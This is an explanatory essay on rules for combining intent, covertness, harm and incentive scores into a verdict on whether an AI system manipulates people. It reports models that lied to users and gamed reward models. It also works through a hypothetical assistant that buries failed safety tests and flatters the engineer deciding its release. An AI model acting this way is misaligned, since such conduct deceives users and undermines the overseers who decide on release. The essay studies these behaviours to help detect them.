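# Combining intent, covertness, harm and incentive scores into one manipulation verdict

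## The four criteria and why they need a combining rule

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people manipulate one another, and more recently researchers have asked when an artificial intelligence (AI) system does the same. For instance, a chatbot might play on a user's loneliness to keep a conversation going, or a recommender system might shift its users' tastes toward whatever it can predict most easily. There is no generally agreed definition of manipulation, but many proposed definitions use the same four criteria: whether the system had an incentive to influence the person, whether it intended to, whether the influence was hidden, and whether it did harm.

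Suppose that each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores more characteristic of manipulation. Anyone applying the definition then needs a verdict rule, a function that turns the four scores into "manipulative" or "not manipulative." The choice of rule matters because developers train AI systems against such verdicts, and training tends to produce whatever manipulative behavior the rule fails to flag.

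### What a manipulation verdict is for

In training, a verdict works as a penalty. Developers improve a language model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models this way on approval from simulated users. The models learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage users' plans to steal or take drugs, because those answers earned approval. The researchers then had a second language model judge the conversations and removed the ones it found harmful before they could be used as good examples. Their setup had about 128,000 opening situations, so the verdicts had to be automated and inexpensive.

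Before a model is released, testers can use human participants to reach a verdict on manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, either talked with the model or read a set of information cards, and then gave their final view. They also faced tasks with real consequences, including one that involved money. The team counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured how much the model influenced participants. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the model's influence, so neither measurement could replace the other. Google DeepMind (2026) has also added an exploratory capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework,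 to track models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically.

A verdict can also be grounds for banning a system. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. The ban in the June 2023 draft covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones when they distort a person's decisions in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) examines that draft clause by clause. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of hidden intentions in language models, points out that enforcing such a ban requires a reliable way to detect the behaviour.

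Developers also write their own prohibitions, and the most important of these concern the people who oversee the system. An engineer who decides whether to release a model can guard against anything else it might do. If the model can influence that engineer unnoticed, the other safeguards become much less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them to be broadly safe before anything else, so that humans can oversee AI during the current phase of development. *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but makes an exception where errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, and where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Influence over overseers plausibly meets the first two conditions, which supports using a fixed verdict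 rule there even if one prefers case-by-case judgement elsewhere.

### The four criteria

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger (2023) reviewed accounts of manipulation from other fields and found that possible notions of manipulation depend on four concepts: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They also reviewed ways to measure each concept, but doubted that most of these could be used in a definition unchanged.

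**Incentive.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward or decreases its loss in training. If a recommender system receives more reward when its users become more predictable, it has an incentive to make them more predictable, whether or not any engineer intended this. One can look for an incentive by drawing the training setup as a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's output, through the person's beliefs or preferences, to the reward.

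An incentive to manipulate is a feature of the training setup, while manipulation is something a system does. Training may never find the strategy that the reward would favour. A language model trained on human writing can also reproduce a swindler's tactics without ever being rewarded for deceiving anyone. An incentive is a good reason to look for manipulation, but it proves little, and a system without one may still manipulate.

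The **intent** criterion separates systematic influence from influence that happens by chance. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition concerns patterns of behaviour and doesn't assume consciousness or any particular process inside the machine. Franklin and colleagues relay a test with four conditions: the system had other actions available, it can recognize when the outcome occurs, it predicts that the action will lead to the outcome, and the outcome benefits the system.

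Each of those conditions is hard to establish from outside. A model's written reasoning can be misleading evidence. Williams and colleagues found that their trained models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and earlier work had shown that such reasoning need not reflect how a model reaches its answer. More basically, a definition that requires intent would miss systems that influence people out of habit, without planning the effect, even though they can do as much damage as systems that plan it.

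**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Knowing the system's general aim is not enough, because a customer who knows that a salesman wants a sale may still miss the trick that produces it. A tester can measure covertness by asking people after a conversation what the system was trying to change and how, then comparing their answers with what it was doing.

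Of the four criteria, Carroll and colleagues think only covertness is likely to be a prerequisite for manipulation. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, since a person who sees an attempt at influence can weigh it and refuse. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) bases its whole definition on covertness, so that an AI system manipulates when it covertly steers a user toward an objective the user cannot see. Franklin and colleagues are less sure, because people often know that someone is guilt-tripping them and it works anyway. They would keep covertness as a good proxy and watch for the cases where it fails. This is a serious objection, because if covertness is a prerequisite, a system can avoid a verdict of manipulation by being open about the pressure it applies.

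**Harm.** Influence harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so measuring harm requires a baseline. Akbulut and colleagues used participants who read information cards as their baseline, but a different one, such as an honest human adviser, could give a different result. They measured changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm, because no ethics board would let them harm participants.

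There are two reasons against making harm part of the definition of manipulation. First, manipulation can be paternalistic and benefit its target, as when someone tricks a friend into seeing a doctor. Second, influence can change what a person values, and it is then unclear whether the old values or the new ones should decide if the person is worse off. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does *process harm*, because it subverts a person's capacity to deliberate, whereas *outcome harm* depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the result goes against the person's interests. If process harm counts, everything already judged manipulative is harmful by definition, and the harm score adds no information. From here on, harm therefore means outcome harm, including harm that is likely but has not yet happened.

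### A space of definitions without a rule

Carroll and colleagues mainly map the possible definitions of manipulation, but they also propose one of their own. They count influence as manipulative when it is intentional and covert, and when the system behaves as if changing the person would earn it a reward. This definition leaves out harm, and the "as if" shifts the focus from the system's reward to its conduct. It is not yet a rule for reaching a verdict, because they treat covertness as a matter of degree but don't specify how much is enough, or whether very strong intent could make up for slight covertness.

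Other authors combine the criteria differently. Franklin and colleagues look for incentive, intent and a high degree of covertness together. The draft AI Act joins its conditions with both "or" and "and": the technique must be subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and significant harm must be at least likely. If a system deliberately influences someone in a well-hidden way, has every incentive to do so, and hurts nobody, Franklin and colleagues' framework would classify the influence as manipulative, but the draft law would not prohibit it. People applying the two rules could agree on all four scores and still reach different verdicts, because the rules combine the scores differently.

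### Why a rule that describes well may fail under pressure

A combining rule that is right in most cases is good enough for describing behaviour, but not when an optimizer is working against it. An optimizer is a training process or agent that searches for whatever gets the most reward under a fixed rule, which it can do without intending to deceive anyone.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies this to language models. Developers cannot optimize what they actually want, so they optimize a measurable proxy for it. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Later, the model produces unfamiliar kinds of output, and their scores depend mostly on superficial features.

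A small calculation in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen even with a proxy that looks sound. A model produces three answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is a blend, 60 percent acceptability and 40 percent a spurious feature on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0:

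- first answer: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- second answer: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48
- third answer: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64

Before optimization, the reward looks informative because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third is very rare. Average acceptability is about 0.74. An optimizer that always picks the answer with the highest reward will pick the third, and average acceptability drops to 0.4.

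Real training runs behave much the same. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write stories and another to counsel patients. Each was trained against a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. In both tasks the reward kept rising, while scores on an independent benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60 percent of the counselling replies opened with "Okay". *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the wider literature as showing that the gap between proxy and true quality widens as optimization pressure grows, and that this gap is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

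In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky writes that the maximum of a scoring function often lies at an extreme edge of the possible solutions, far from the typical case its designer had in mind. If the goal is as many smiling faces as possible, for example, the best solution is an enormous number of microscopic ones. He cites a version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. If a definition of manipulation has several criteria but leaves out harm, then harm is unconstrained, and maximizing the reward can push it to an extreme.

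A yes-or-no verdict leaves this pressure in place. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that earns 1 if a cauldron holds enough water and 0 otherwise. The agent may still take extreme measures, because they raise the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

When a designer bans an optimizer's preferred option, the new best option is often a close neighbour of the old one, altered just enough to escape the ban. This pattern is called the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Something similar happens in tax and company law, where an outlawed scheme comes back in a form that barely respects the letter of the statute. The pattern depends on the domain having too many similar options for the designer to list. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a designer can reliably forbid the centre square, because no other square is almost the centre. But forbidding an AI system to make people happy by giving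 them heroin still leaves it all the other drugs.

Williams and colleagues saw something similar in the booking task, where their models had learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. Filtering out the conversations that the judge flagged stopped the lie, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, with remarks about the weather at the destination, which is harder to catch. The experiment of Baldo and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. They retrained their counselling reward model on roughly 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the tricks they had found. In the next training run, the model exploited it again, mostly through different tricks, so a patch can fail even when the new tricks don't closely resemble the old ones.

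### Five behaviours to score

We can compare verdict rules using an example with made-up behaviours and numbers. A company uses an AI assistant to summarize test results for the engineer who decides whether to release the assistant's next version. Past training rewarded the assistant when releases went ahead and, a little less strongly, when engineers rated its summaries highly.

| Behaviour | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Incentive |
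|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buried warning | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Open guilt appeal | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Habitual flattery | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Hidden harmless nudge | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Plain argument | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the buried warning example, an assistant reports a failed safety test in a footnote on the last page. Across many summaries, it footnotes failures that could block a release but not trivial ones, which suggests planning. Intent is 0.7 rather than higher because a cautious observer could attribute some of the pattern to clumsy layout. Covertness is 0.9 because the engineer doesn't know that the placement is steering the decision. Harm is 0.6 because a faulty version may be released, though a later check could still catch the fault. Incentive is 0.8 because training rewarded approval most.

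*Open guilt appeal.* The assistant writes that the whole team has given up its weekends for this release and that a delay would let everyone down. The message's only function is to sway the engineer, so intent is 0.9. The pressure is open, so covertness is only 0.2, though the appeal may still work, as Franklin and colleagues' point about guilt trips suggests. Harm is 0.5 because the engineer can still read all the test results. The incentive is the same as for the buried warning.

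*Habitual flattery.* The assistant opens every summary by praising the engineer's sharp eye. It does this whether or not a release is at stake and whether or not the praise has any effect, so intent is 0.2. The habit is left over from training on ratings, much like the counselling model's "Okay". The engineer takes the compliments as friendliness and does not notice becoming less critical, so covertness is 0.8. Over many releases the lost scrutiny adds up, so harm is 0.5. Flattery improves ratings, the slightly weaker of the two rewards, so incentive is 0.7.

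In the *hidden harmless nudge* case, the assistant spreads the more surprising results through the document so that the engineer will read to the end instead of skimming, without telling the engineer. The arrangement is deliberate, so intent is 0.8, and the engineer is unaware of it, so covertness is 0.9. Harm is 0.1 because nothing is missing or distorted and the engineer is, if anything, better informed. Incentive is only 0.4 because a thorough read improves the ratings just a little and may turn up a reason to delay.

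In the plain argument case, the assistant openly recommends release and gives its reasons along with the evidence against them. Akbulut and colleagues would class this as rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and leaves people free to test the evidence. Covertness and harm are both 0.1. But intent is 0.8 because the assistant is trying to change the engineer's mind, and incentive is 0.8 because a successful argument earns the same reward as a successful trick.

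Most people would call the buried warning manipulative and the plain argument acceptable, and would disagree about the three in between. Yet the plain argument scores higher than the buried warning on intent and the same on incentive. The two differ on covertness, but on that criterion the harmless nudge scores the same as the buried warning, and the guilt appeal scores close to honest argument. The buried warning has the highest harm score by a margin of 0.1, which is weak support for a verdict because the choice of baseline alone could change the score by more than that.

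## Making the four scores fit to be combined

An average of the four scores, each between 0 and 1, is meaningful only if all four describe the same conduct and a tenth of a point on one criterion is worth a known amount on another. Before choosing a rule for combining the scores, a tester therefore has to check what each one describes, what kind of scale it uses, whether two criteria count the same fact, and whether the scores rise and fall together.

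### What each score describes

Incentive belongs to a training setup, intent to a system, covertness to a system and a person together, and harm to an outcome.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a system's incentive depends not only on the reward function but also on the training data, the system's power over people and the time span over which training adds up rewards. A recommender system cannot addict someone with a single recommendation, but training may reward it for doing so over many. Because the incentive comes from this setup, all messages that serve the same rewarded end share it. The buried warning, the guilt appeal and the plain argument therefore all score 0.8 for incentive.

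Evidence of intent comes from many cases. Carroll and colleagues want the concept to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives, and nobody can tell from one message whether a system does so reliably. The case against the buried warning also depends on a pattern across many summaries.

Covertness depends on the reader and can change over time. A footnote on the last page that misleads a new engineer will not mislead a colleague who designed the report template and always turns to that page first. The placement stops being covert to the engineer once someone points it out.

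Harm often builds up slowly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of years lost to mindless scrolling, a loss that no single video causes. Akbulut and colleagues add that small harms to individuals may amount to a large harm to society.

Suppose the company's monitoring software scores each message separately and flags a message when all four scores reach 0.5. Judged as a pattern, the buried warning scores at least 0.6 on all four, which is high enough to be flagged. But one summary with one footnote might get 0.3 for intent, since it could be an accident, and 0.1 for harm, since a single summary rarely decides a release. The software then flags none of the messages that make up the pattern. The incentive score doesn't help distinguish honest messages from dishonest ones, because it is 0.8 for every message that argues for release.

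Scoring the whole system at once creates the opposite problem. An assistant might openly plead with engineers (intent 0.9), quietly arrange results to keep them reading (covertness 0.9), and cause one faulty release through an honest mistake (harm 0.7). If a tester takes the highest score on each criterion from anywhere in the assistant's record, the assistant exceeds every threshold, even though no single action was intended, hidden and harmful.

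A better unit is a course of conduct, meaning one kind of influence by one system on one person or group over a stated period. The five example behaviours already fit this definition. Testers can score covertness and harm on the conduct itself. For incentive and intent, they can draw on the training setup and the system's behaviour elsewhere, provided that evidence concerns the same kind of influence.

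They also have to decide whose incentive and intent they are scoring. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act*, one could look to the designers, the product, the user or the foreseeable effects of the system. The scores can differ a great deal depending on the choice. If the designers wanted only accurate summaries, their intent to bury warnings is close to 0, while the assistant's is 0.7. Foreseeability is closer to negligence than to intent. A regulator could defend any of these choices, but taking the incentive from the company and the intent from the assistant would combine one party's motives with another party's conduct.

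### What kind of number each score is

An intent score of 0.7 could mean there is a 70 percent chance the assistant planned the effect. It could also mean the assistant certainly planned it, but only to a moderate extent, or only that this behaviour ranks above some others for intent.

The example scores mix these meanings. The buried warning's 0.7 for intent reflects doubt about whether there was a plan, while its 0.9 for covertness reflects how much the engineer misses. Its 0.6 for harm combines the seriousness of a faulty release with the chance that a later check prevents it. This blending can give a small chance of disaster the same score as a nuisance that is certain to happen. It is clearer to first describe what would count, for instance "the engineer could not name the way the summary steered the decision", and then separately estimate how likely that description is to fit.

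Degrees come on different scales too. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) distinguish three that matter here:

- An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. One behaviour is more harmful than another, but not by any particular amount.
- An *interval* scale also gives meaningful differences, as with temperature in Celsius, but its zero is arbitrary.
- A *ratio* scale has a true zero as well, so that one thing can be twice as much as another, as with length.

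Money lost to a swindle is measured on a ratio scale. A developer with the training code might measure an incentive in units of reward, while an outside tester may only be able to rank incentives from weak to strong.

The difference matters when anyone averages the scores. Suppose two testers rank three behaviours in the same order of harm, but the second reserves high scores for catastrophes. The first gives the behaviours harm scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, while the second gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. All other scores are the same.

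| Behaviour | Harm, first tester | Average of four scores | Harm, second tester | Average of four scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open guilt appeal | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.525 |
| Hidden harmless nudge | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The guilt appeal looks more manipulative than the nudge on the first tester's scale but less manipulative on the second tester's. A cut-off of 0.58 flags only the guilt appeal on the first scale, but no cut-off can do that on the second, where the nudge has the higher average. If harm scores express only an order, neither tester is wrong, and the averages depend on an arbitrary choice of spacing between the scores.

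A threshold on harm avoids this problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 on the first tester's scale, which corresponds to 0.15 on the second tester's. The guilt appeal reaches the threshold on both scales, and the nudge reaches it on neither. This holds for any rescaling *f* that preserves order, because a score *s* is at least *t* exactly when *f*(*s*) is at least *f*(*t*). But the threshold must be rescaled along with the scores. If a team adopted the second scale and kept the threshold at 0.4, even the buried warning, now at 0.3, would no longer count as harmful.

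Interval scales are easier to average. If someone doubles every harm score, halving the weight on harm restores the old results, and if the zero point shifts, moving the cut-off corrects for it. Neither change can correct for the second tester's scale, because it shrinks the gap between 0.1 and 0.5 to a quarter of its size but leaves the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 unchanged. Quadrupling the weight on harm would restore the larger gap but make the smaller one count four times as much as before.

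**Whether unlike scales can be combined.** Many concepts besides manipulation depend on several dimensions. Hedden and Nebel suggest that a person's welfare might depend on pleasure, which has a ratio scale, satisfied preferences, which have an interval scale, and the contemplation of beauty, which can only be ranked. One way to combine these dimensions is to "dumb down" the richer ones by treating them as rankings too, which loses information. Another is to "smart up" the poorer ones, for example by scoring each item by the number of others it beats. This is arbitrary, because a behaviour's harm score would rise whenever a tester added harmless behaviours to the list.

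The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved a result that seems to rule out any good method. Suppose the criteria fall into at least two groups, with no common measure between the groups, and we want a method of ranking behaviours from least to most manipulative that meets these conditions:

- It gives a complete and consistent ranking for every possible set of scores.
- How two behaviours compare depends only on their own scores.
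- A behaviour that scores higher on every criterion ranks higher overall.
- Very small changes in the scores never overturn a strict ranking.
- The ranking stays the same when someone rescales one group's scores in a way that its type of scale allows.

Khmelnitskaya showed that under any such method, one group determines the whole ranking and the others never count, even to break ties. If none of our four criteria shares a measure with another, a single criterion therefore determines the ranking. Roughly, this is because trading off harm against covertness requires a fixed exchange rate between them, and no rate stays fixed if the harm scale can be stretched without stretching the covertness scale.

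Hedden and Nebel consider several solutions. One is to allow sudden jumps, so that covertness, for example, always comes first and harm only breaks ties. They find such strict priorities too extreme for most concepts. They prefer to reject the condition about rescaling, because it doesn't distinguish a change of units from a real change. If the numbers for the lengths of some objects all double, someone may have switched from inches to half-inches, or the objects may really be twice as long. A change of units should not affect a ranking. But once the scores are quantities with units, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5, there is no general reason for the ranking to stay the same when the quantities themselves change.

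This removes the obstacle to a weighted score, but someone still has to define a point of harm, perhaps as a sum of money or a number of faulty releases, and decide how much covertness should count the same as one point of harm. Hedden and Nebel deliberately defend no particular method for this. Ordinary language is unlikely to settle it either, since D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude in *Multidimensional Adjectives* (2024) that a word with several dimensions often permits more than one way of combining them.

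Khmelnitskaya's theorem does not apply to threshold rules, which only sort behaviours into two classes. Two behaviours in the same class tie even if one scores higher on everything, and a tiny change at a threshold can flip the verdict. Both features violate conditions of the theorem. Threshold rules also ignore how far a score is above the threshold, so harm just above it counts the same as a catastrophe. This loses information when someone has measured harm in money, but not when the scores are only rankings, as intent and incentive scores often will be.

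### When two criteria count the same fact

Incentive and intent overlap. Training that rewards a behaviour tends to produce systems that pursue it, so evidence of an incentive is also evidence of intent. Some definitions of intent make the overlap explicit. The four-part test that Franklin and colleagues report requires the outcome to benefit the system, which is close to requiring an incentive. Carroll and colleagues describe another definition, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, on which an intended action must be at least as good as any alternative, judged by the system's own goals and model of the world.

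An average of the four scores can count one discovery twice. Suppose a tester has given some behaviour 0.4 for incentive and 0.5 for intent, and then learns that training rewarded approvals. The tester raises incentive to 0.8 and, because planning now seems more plausible, raises intent to 0.7. With equal weights, this one fact about training raises the average by 0.15, when the weight on incentive was supposed to limit its effect to 0.10.

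The overlap also affects count rules. A rule that requires any two of the four criteria, with every threshold at 0.5, would classify the plain argument as manipulative, because it scores 0.8 on both incentive and intent and 0.1 on the rest. The only facts behind those two high scores are that training rewarded releases and that the assistant openly argues for one. A rule that requires all four criteria cannot count a fact twice, but the overlap can still make a criterion redundant. If intent always implied an incentive, the incentive threshold would never change a verdict.

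Treating incentive and intent as one criterion would lose the cases where a system has an incentive but never acts on it, or manipulates without one. One remedy is to average the two scores and give that average the weight of a single criterion. This lowers the plain argument's overall score from 0.45 to 0.33 and leaves the buried warning at 0.75. The behaviours in between change order, with the guilt appeal falling from 0.60 to 0.52 and habitual flattery rising from 0.55 to 0.58. Grouping two criteria can therefore matter as much as the choice of weights.

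Another remedy is to find evidence of intent that does not depend on knowing the reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest building on work by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose the company tells the assistant that engineers will now see the last page first. If the assistant then moves the serious failures to the middle, the footnotes were a means of keeping them out of sight. Habit or clumsy layout becomes a more likely explanation if it leaves them where they were. Investigators can then use the incentive to choose which behaviours to test, without counting it in the verdict. This seems the better remedy where testers can run the experiment. It also fits the view of Carroll and colleagues that incentives matter greatly for preventing manipulation, whether or not they belong in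 its definition.

Criteria can also be correlated without double counting. For example, a system that plans its influence may hide it better, so intent and covertness tend to go together. Planning and hiding are still separate facts, and a rule can properly count both.

### Whether the criteria rise and fall together

If all four scores were always high or low together, the choice of rule for combining them would hardly matter. Testers could measure whichever criterion was easiest to measure and infer the rest. Akbulut and colleagues measured both attempts at influence and their success, so their study allows a partial check of whether the scores move together.

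It covered public policy, finance and health in each of its three countries. In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal, such as investing in high-speed rail, and could sign a petition or donate part of their payment to a campaign. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake a real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. The supplements, funds and campaigns were made up, as participants learned afterwards.

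About a third of the participants in each domain read one-sided information cards. The others talked with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal. Under *explicit steering*, the model's instructions were to pursue the goal using specific manipulative cues. Under *non-explicit steering*, its instructions were to pursue the goal without deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation.

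A language model checked every response in the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings (such as other people or the news media), casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The table compares the two kinds of steering. An odds ratio of 1 means the conversation had no more effect than the cards.

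| Public policy studies | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% |
| Odds ratio, existing belief strengthened | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Odds ratio, belief reversed | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Odds ratio, petition signed | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Odds ratio, money donated | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Explicit steering produced cues at more than three times the rate of non-explicit steering, but the results were almost the same. Among participants whose beliefs could strengthen, the share whose beliefs did was about 56 percent under explicit steering, 55 percent under non-explicit steering and 47 percent with the cards. No difference between the two kinds of steering was statistically significant.

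Individual cues did not consistently predict success either. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs and behaviour, while those that maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings were more likely to change beliefs. These are correlations, and the team did not adjust them for multiple comparisons. The model may have used fear and guilt mostly with people who were already resisting, which would make those cues look less effective than they are.

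But in the other two domains, finance and health, explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering on three of the eight outcomes. In health, non-explicit steering was even worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The team counted cues only in the policy conversations, where it had validated the language model's judgements, so the study cannot show whether cues explain these differences. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from a focus group, so the weak results in health reflect the baseline as well as the model.

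The study does not measure our four criteria directly. An appeal to guilt may be made openly, and a change of belief may be harmless or even the result of a good argument. Mistakes in spotting cues would also weaken any correlation. But even the outcome measures disagreed with each other. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to act on their final view, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

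Akbulut and colleagues therefore report process and outcome separately and argue against reducing a model's behaviour to a single score. But their cue rate already includes a verdict rule, because a response counts if any one of the eight cues appears. A response with a single mild appeal to guilt raises the rate as much as one with five different cues. If they had required several cues in the same response, both rates would have been lower, and the ratio between them might have changed.

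A score from one setting may not hold in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 13,590 scenarios from six environments, among them bargaining, debate, sales and sorting an inbox. Within each environment, the study varied whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, how large the reward for success was, and how much manipulation would help. In one bargaining scenario, an agent whose true valuation was 1 proposed a fair and balanced outcome and then claimed a valuation of 80.

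They then ranked the models by how often they manipulated when the instructions permitted it, and compared the rankings across five of the environments. Rank correlation runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Over the ten pairs of environments, it averaged 0.055 and ranged from −0.60 to 0.52, with four pairs negative. The model that manipulated most often in debate did so least often in sales.

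With only six models, these correlations are very imprecise. A single correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and none comes close. The study therefore doesn't prove that models lack a general tendency to manipulate, but it gives no support for assuming that they have one. Its other findings also suggest that settings differ. The instructions and the real payoffs mattered most where models could misrepresent what they were going to do, as in bargaining. How much manipulation would help mattered most where they could misrepresent a fact, as in sales.

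Zaman and colleagues also found that describing an incentive in the instructions, such as telling a model that it would be graded on accuracy, had little effect, while changing the payoffs themselves changed behaviour. This supports scoring incentive on the reward structure rather than the wording of a prompt. For intent, it is safest to score the system in a particular setting, because a model's record in bargaining is poor evidence of what it will do when it summarizes safety tests for an engineer.

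## Choosing the verdict rule

Once the scores describe the same conduct on suitable scales, a tester can compare verdict rules by applying each one to the same behaviours. Using the same scores and a threshold of 0.5 throughout, the strictest rule below flags only the buried warning, while the loosest flags all five example behaviours, including the plain argument.

### Five rules, one set of scores

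Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ stand for the scores on intent, covertness, harm and incentive.

| Rule | A behaviour is manipulative if |
|---|---|
| All-must-hold | min(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) ≥ 0.5 |
| Any-is-enough | max(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) ≥ 0.5 |
| Count rule | at least *k* of the four scores are 0.5 or more |
| Weighted score | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ ≥ 0.5, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1 |
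| Geometric mean | (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄)^¼ ≥ 0.5 |

The all-must-hold and any-is-enough rules are the count rule with *k* = 4 and *k* = 1. The plain average is a weighted score with every weight set to ¼. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so one very low score lowers the result much more than it would lower the average, and a single zero makes the result zero.

The open guilt appeal, for example, scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Its plain average is 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.60. Its geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.072 (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.52. In the next table, bold marks a verdict of "manipulative", and the count column is based on at least three of the four scores reaching 0.5.

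| Behaviour | Lowest score (all-must-hold) | Geometric mean | Scores reaching 0.5 (three-of-four) | Plain average | Highest score (any-is-enough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buried warning | **0.6** | **0.74** | **4** | **0.75** | **0.9** |
| Open guilt appeal | 0.2 | **0.52** | **3** | **0.60** | **0.9** |
| Habitual flattery | 0.2 | 0.49 | **3** | **0.55** | **0.8** |
| Hidden harmless nudge | 0.1 | 0.41 | 2 | **0.55** | **0.9** |
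| Plain argument | 0.1 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.45 | **0.8** |

From left to right, each rule flags one more behaviour than the rule before it. Part of this order holds for any scores, because the lowest score is never above the geometric mean, which is never above the plain average, which is never above the highest score. The place of the three-of-four rule depends on the examples. A behaviour with scores of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4 has a geometric mean of 0.63 but only two scores that reach the threshold. One with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has three scores that reach the threshold but an average of only 0.375.

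The plain average and the geometric mean are compensatory, meaning a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Flattery does real harm and the harmless nudge does almost none, yet both have a plain average of 0.55 because the nudge has a much higher intent score.

The plain average can also misclassify honest conduct. Suppose the assistant argues for release with complete determination and training rewards nothing else, so intent and incentive both rise to 1 while covertness and harm stay at 0.1. The average is then 0.55, and an open, fair argument counts as manipulative because the assistant tried harder. Different weights can prevent this. If intent and incentive together carry a weight of 0.4, the same argument scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. But no one can justify choosing 0.4 when the scores only express rankings.

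### Thresholds and sufficient coalitions

Rules that look only at which thresholds a behaviour reaches have a common form. Denis Bouyssou and Thierry Marchant analysed it in 2007 as the *non-compensatory sorting model*, a method for placing options into ordered categories. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, works with the version that has two categories. It needs two things:

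- a threshold for each criterion;
- a family of sufficient coalitions, which is a list of the sets of criteria that together justify the verdict.

To reach a verdict, a tester notes which criteria reach their thresholds and checks whether that set of criteria is on the list of sets that count as manipulation. If a set is on the list, every larger set that contains it must be too, because extra evidence of manipulation should never clear a behaviour.

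We can specify a verdict rule by listing only its smallest sufficient coalitions, since adding criteria to a sufficient coalition keeps it sufficient. The all-must-hold rule has one such coalition, containing all four criteria. The any-is-enough rule has four, each containing a single criterion. The three-of-four rule also has four, each containing three criteria.

Four criteria allow 168 such families. Two are trivial because the verdict never varies. If no coalition suffices, nothing is manipulative, and if even the empty coalition suffices, everything is. The number of families rises from 20 with three criteria to 7,581 with five and more than 7.8 million with six.

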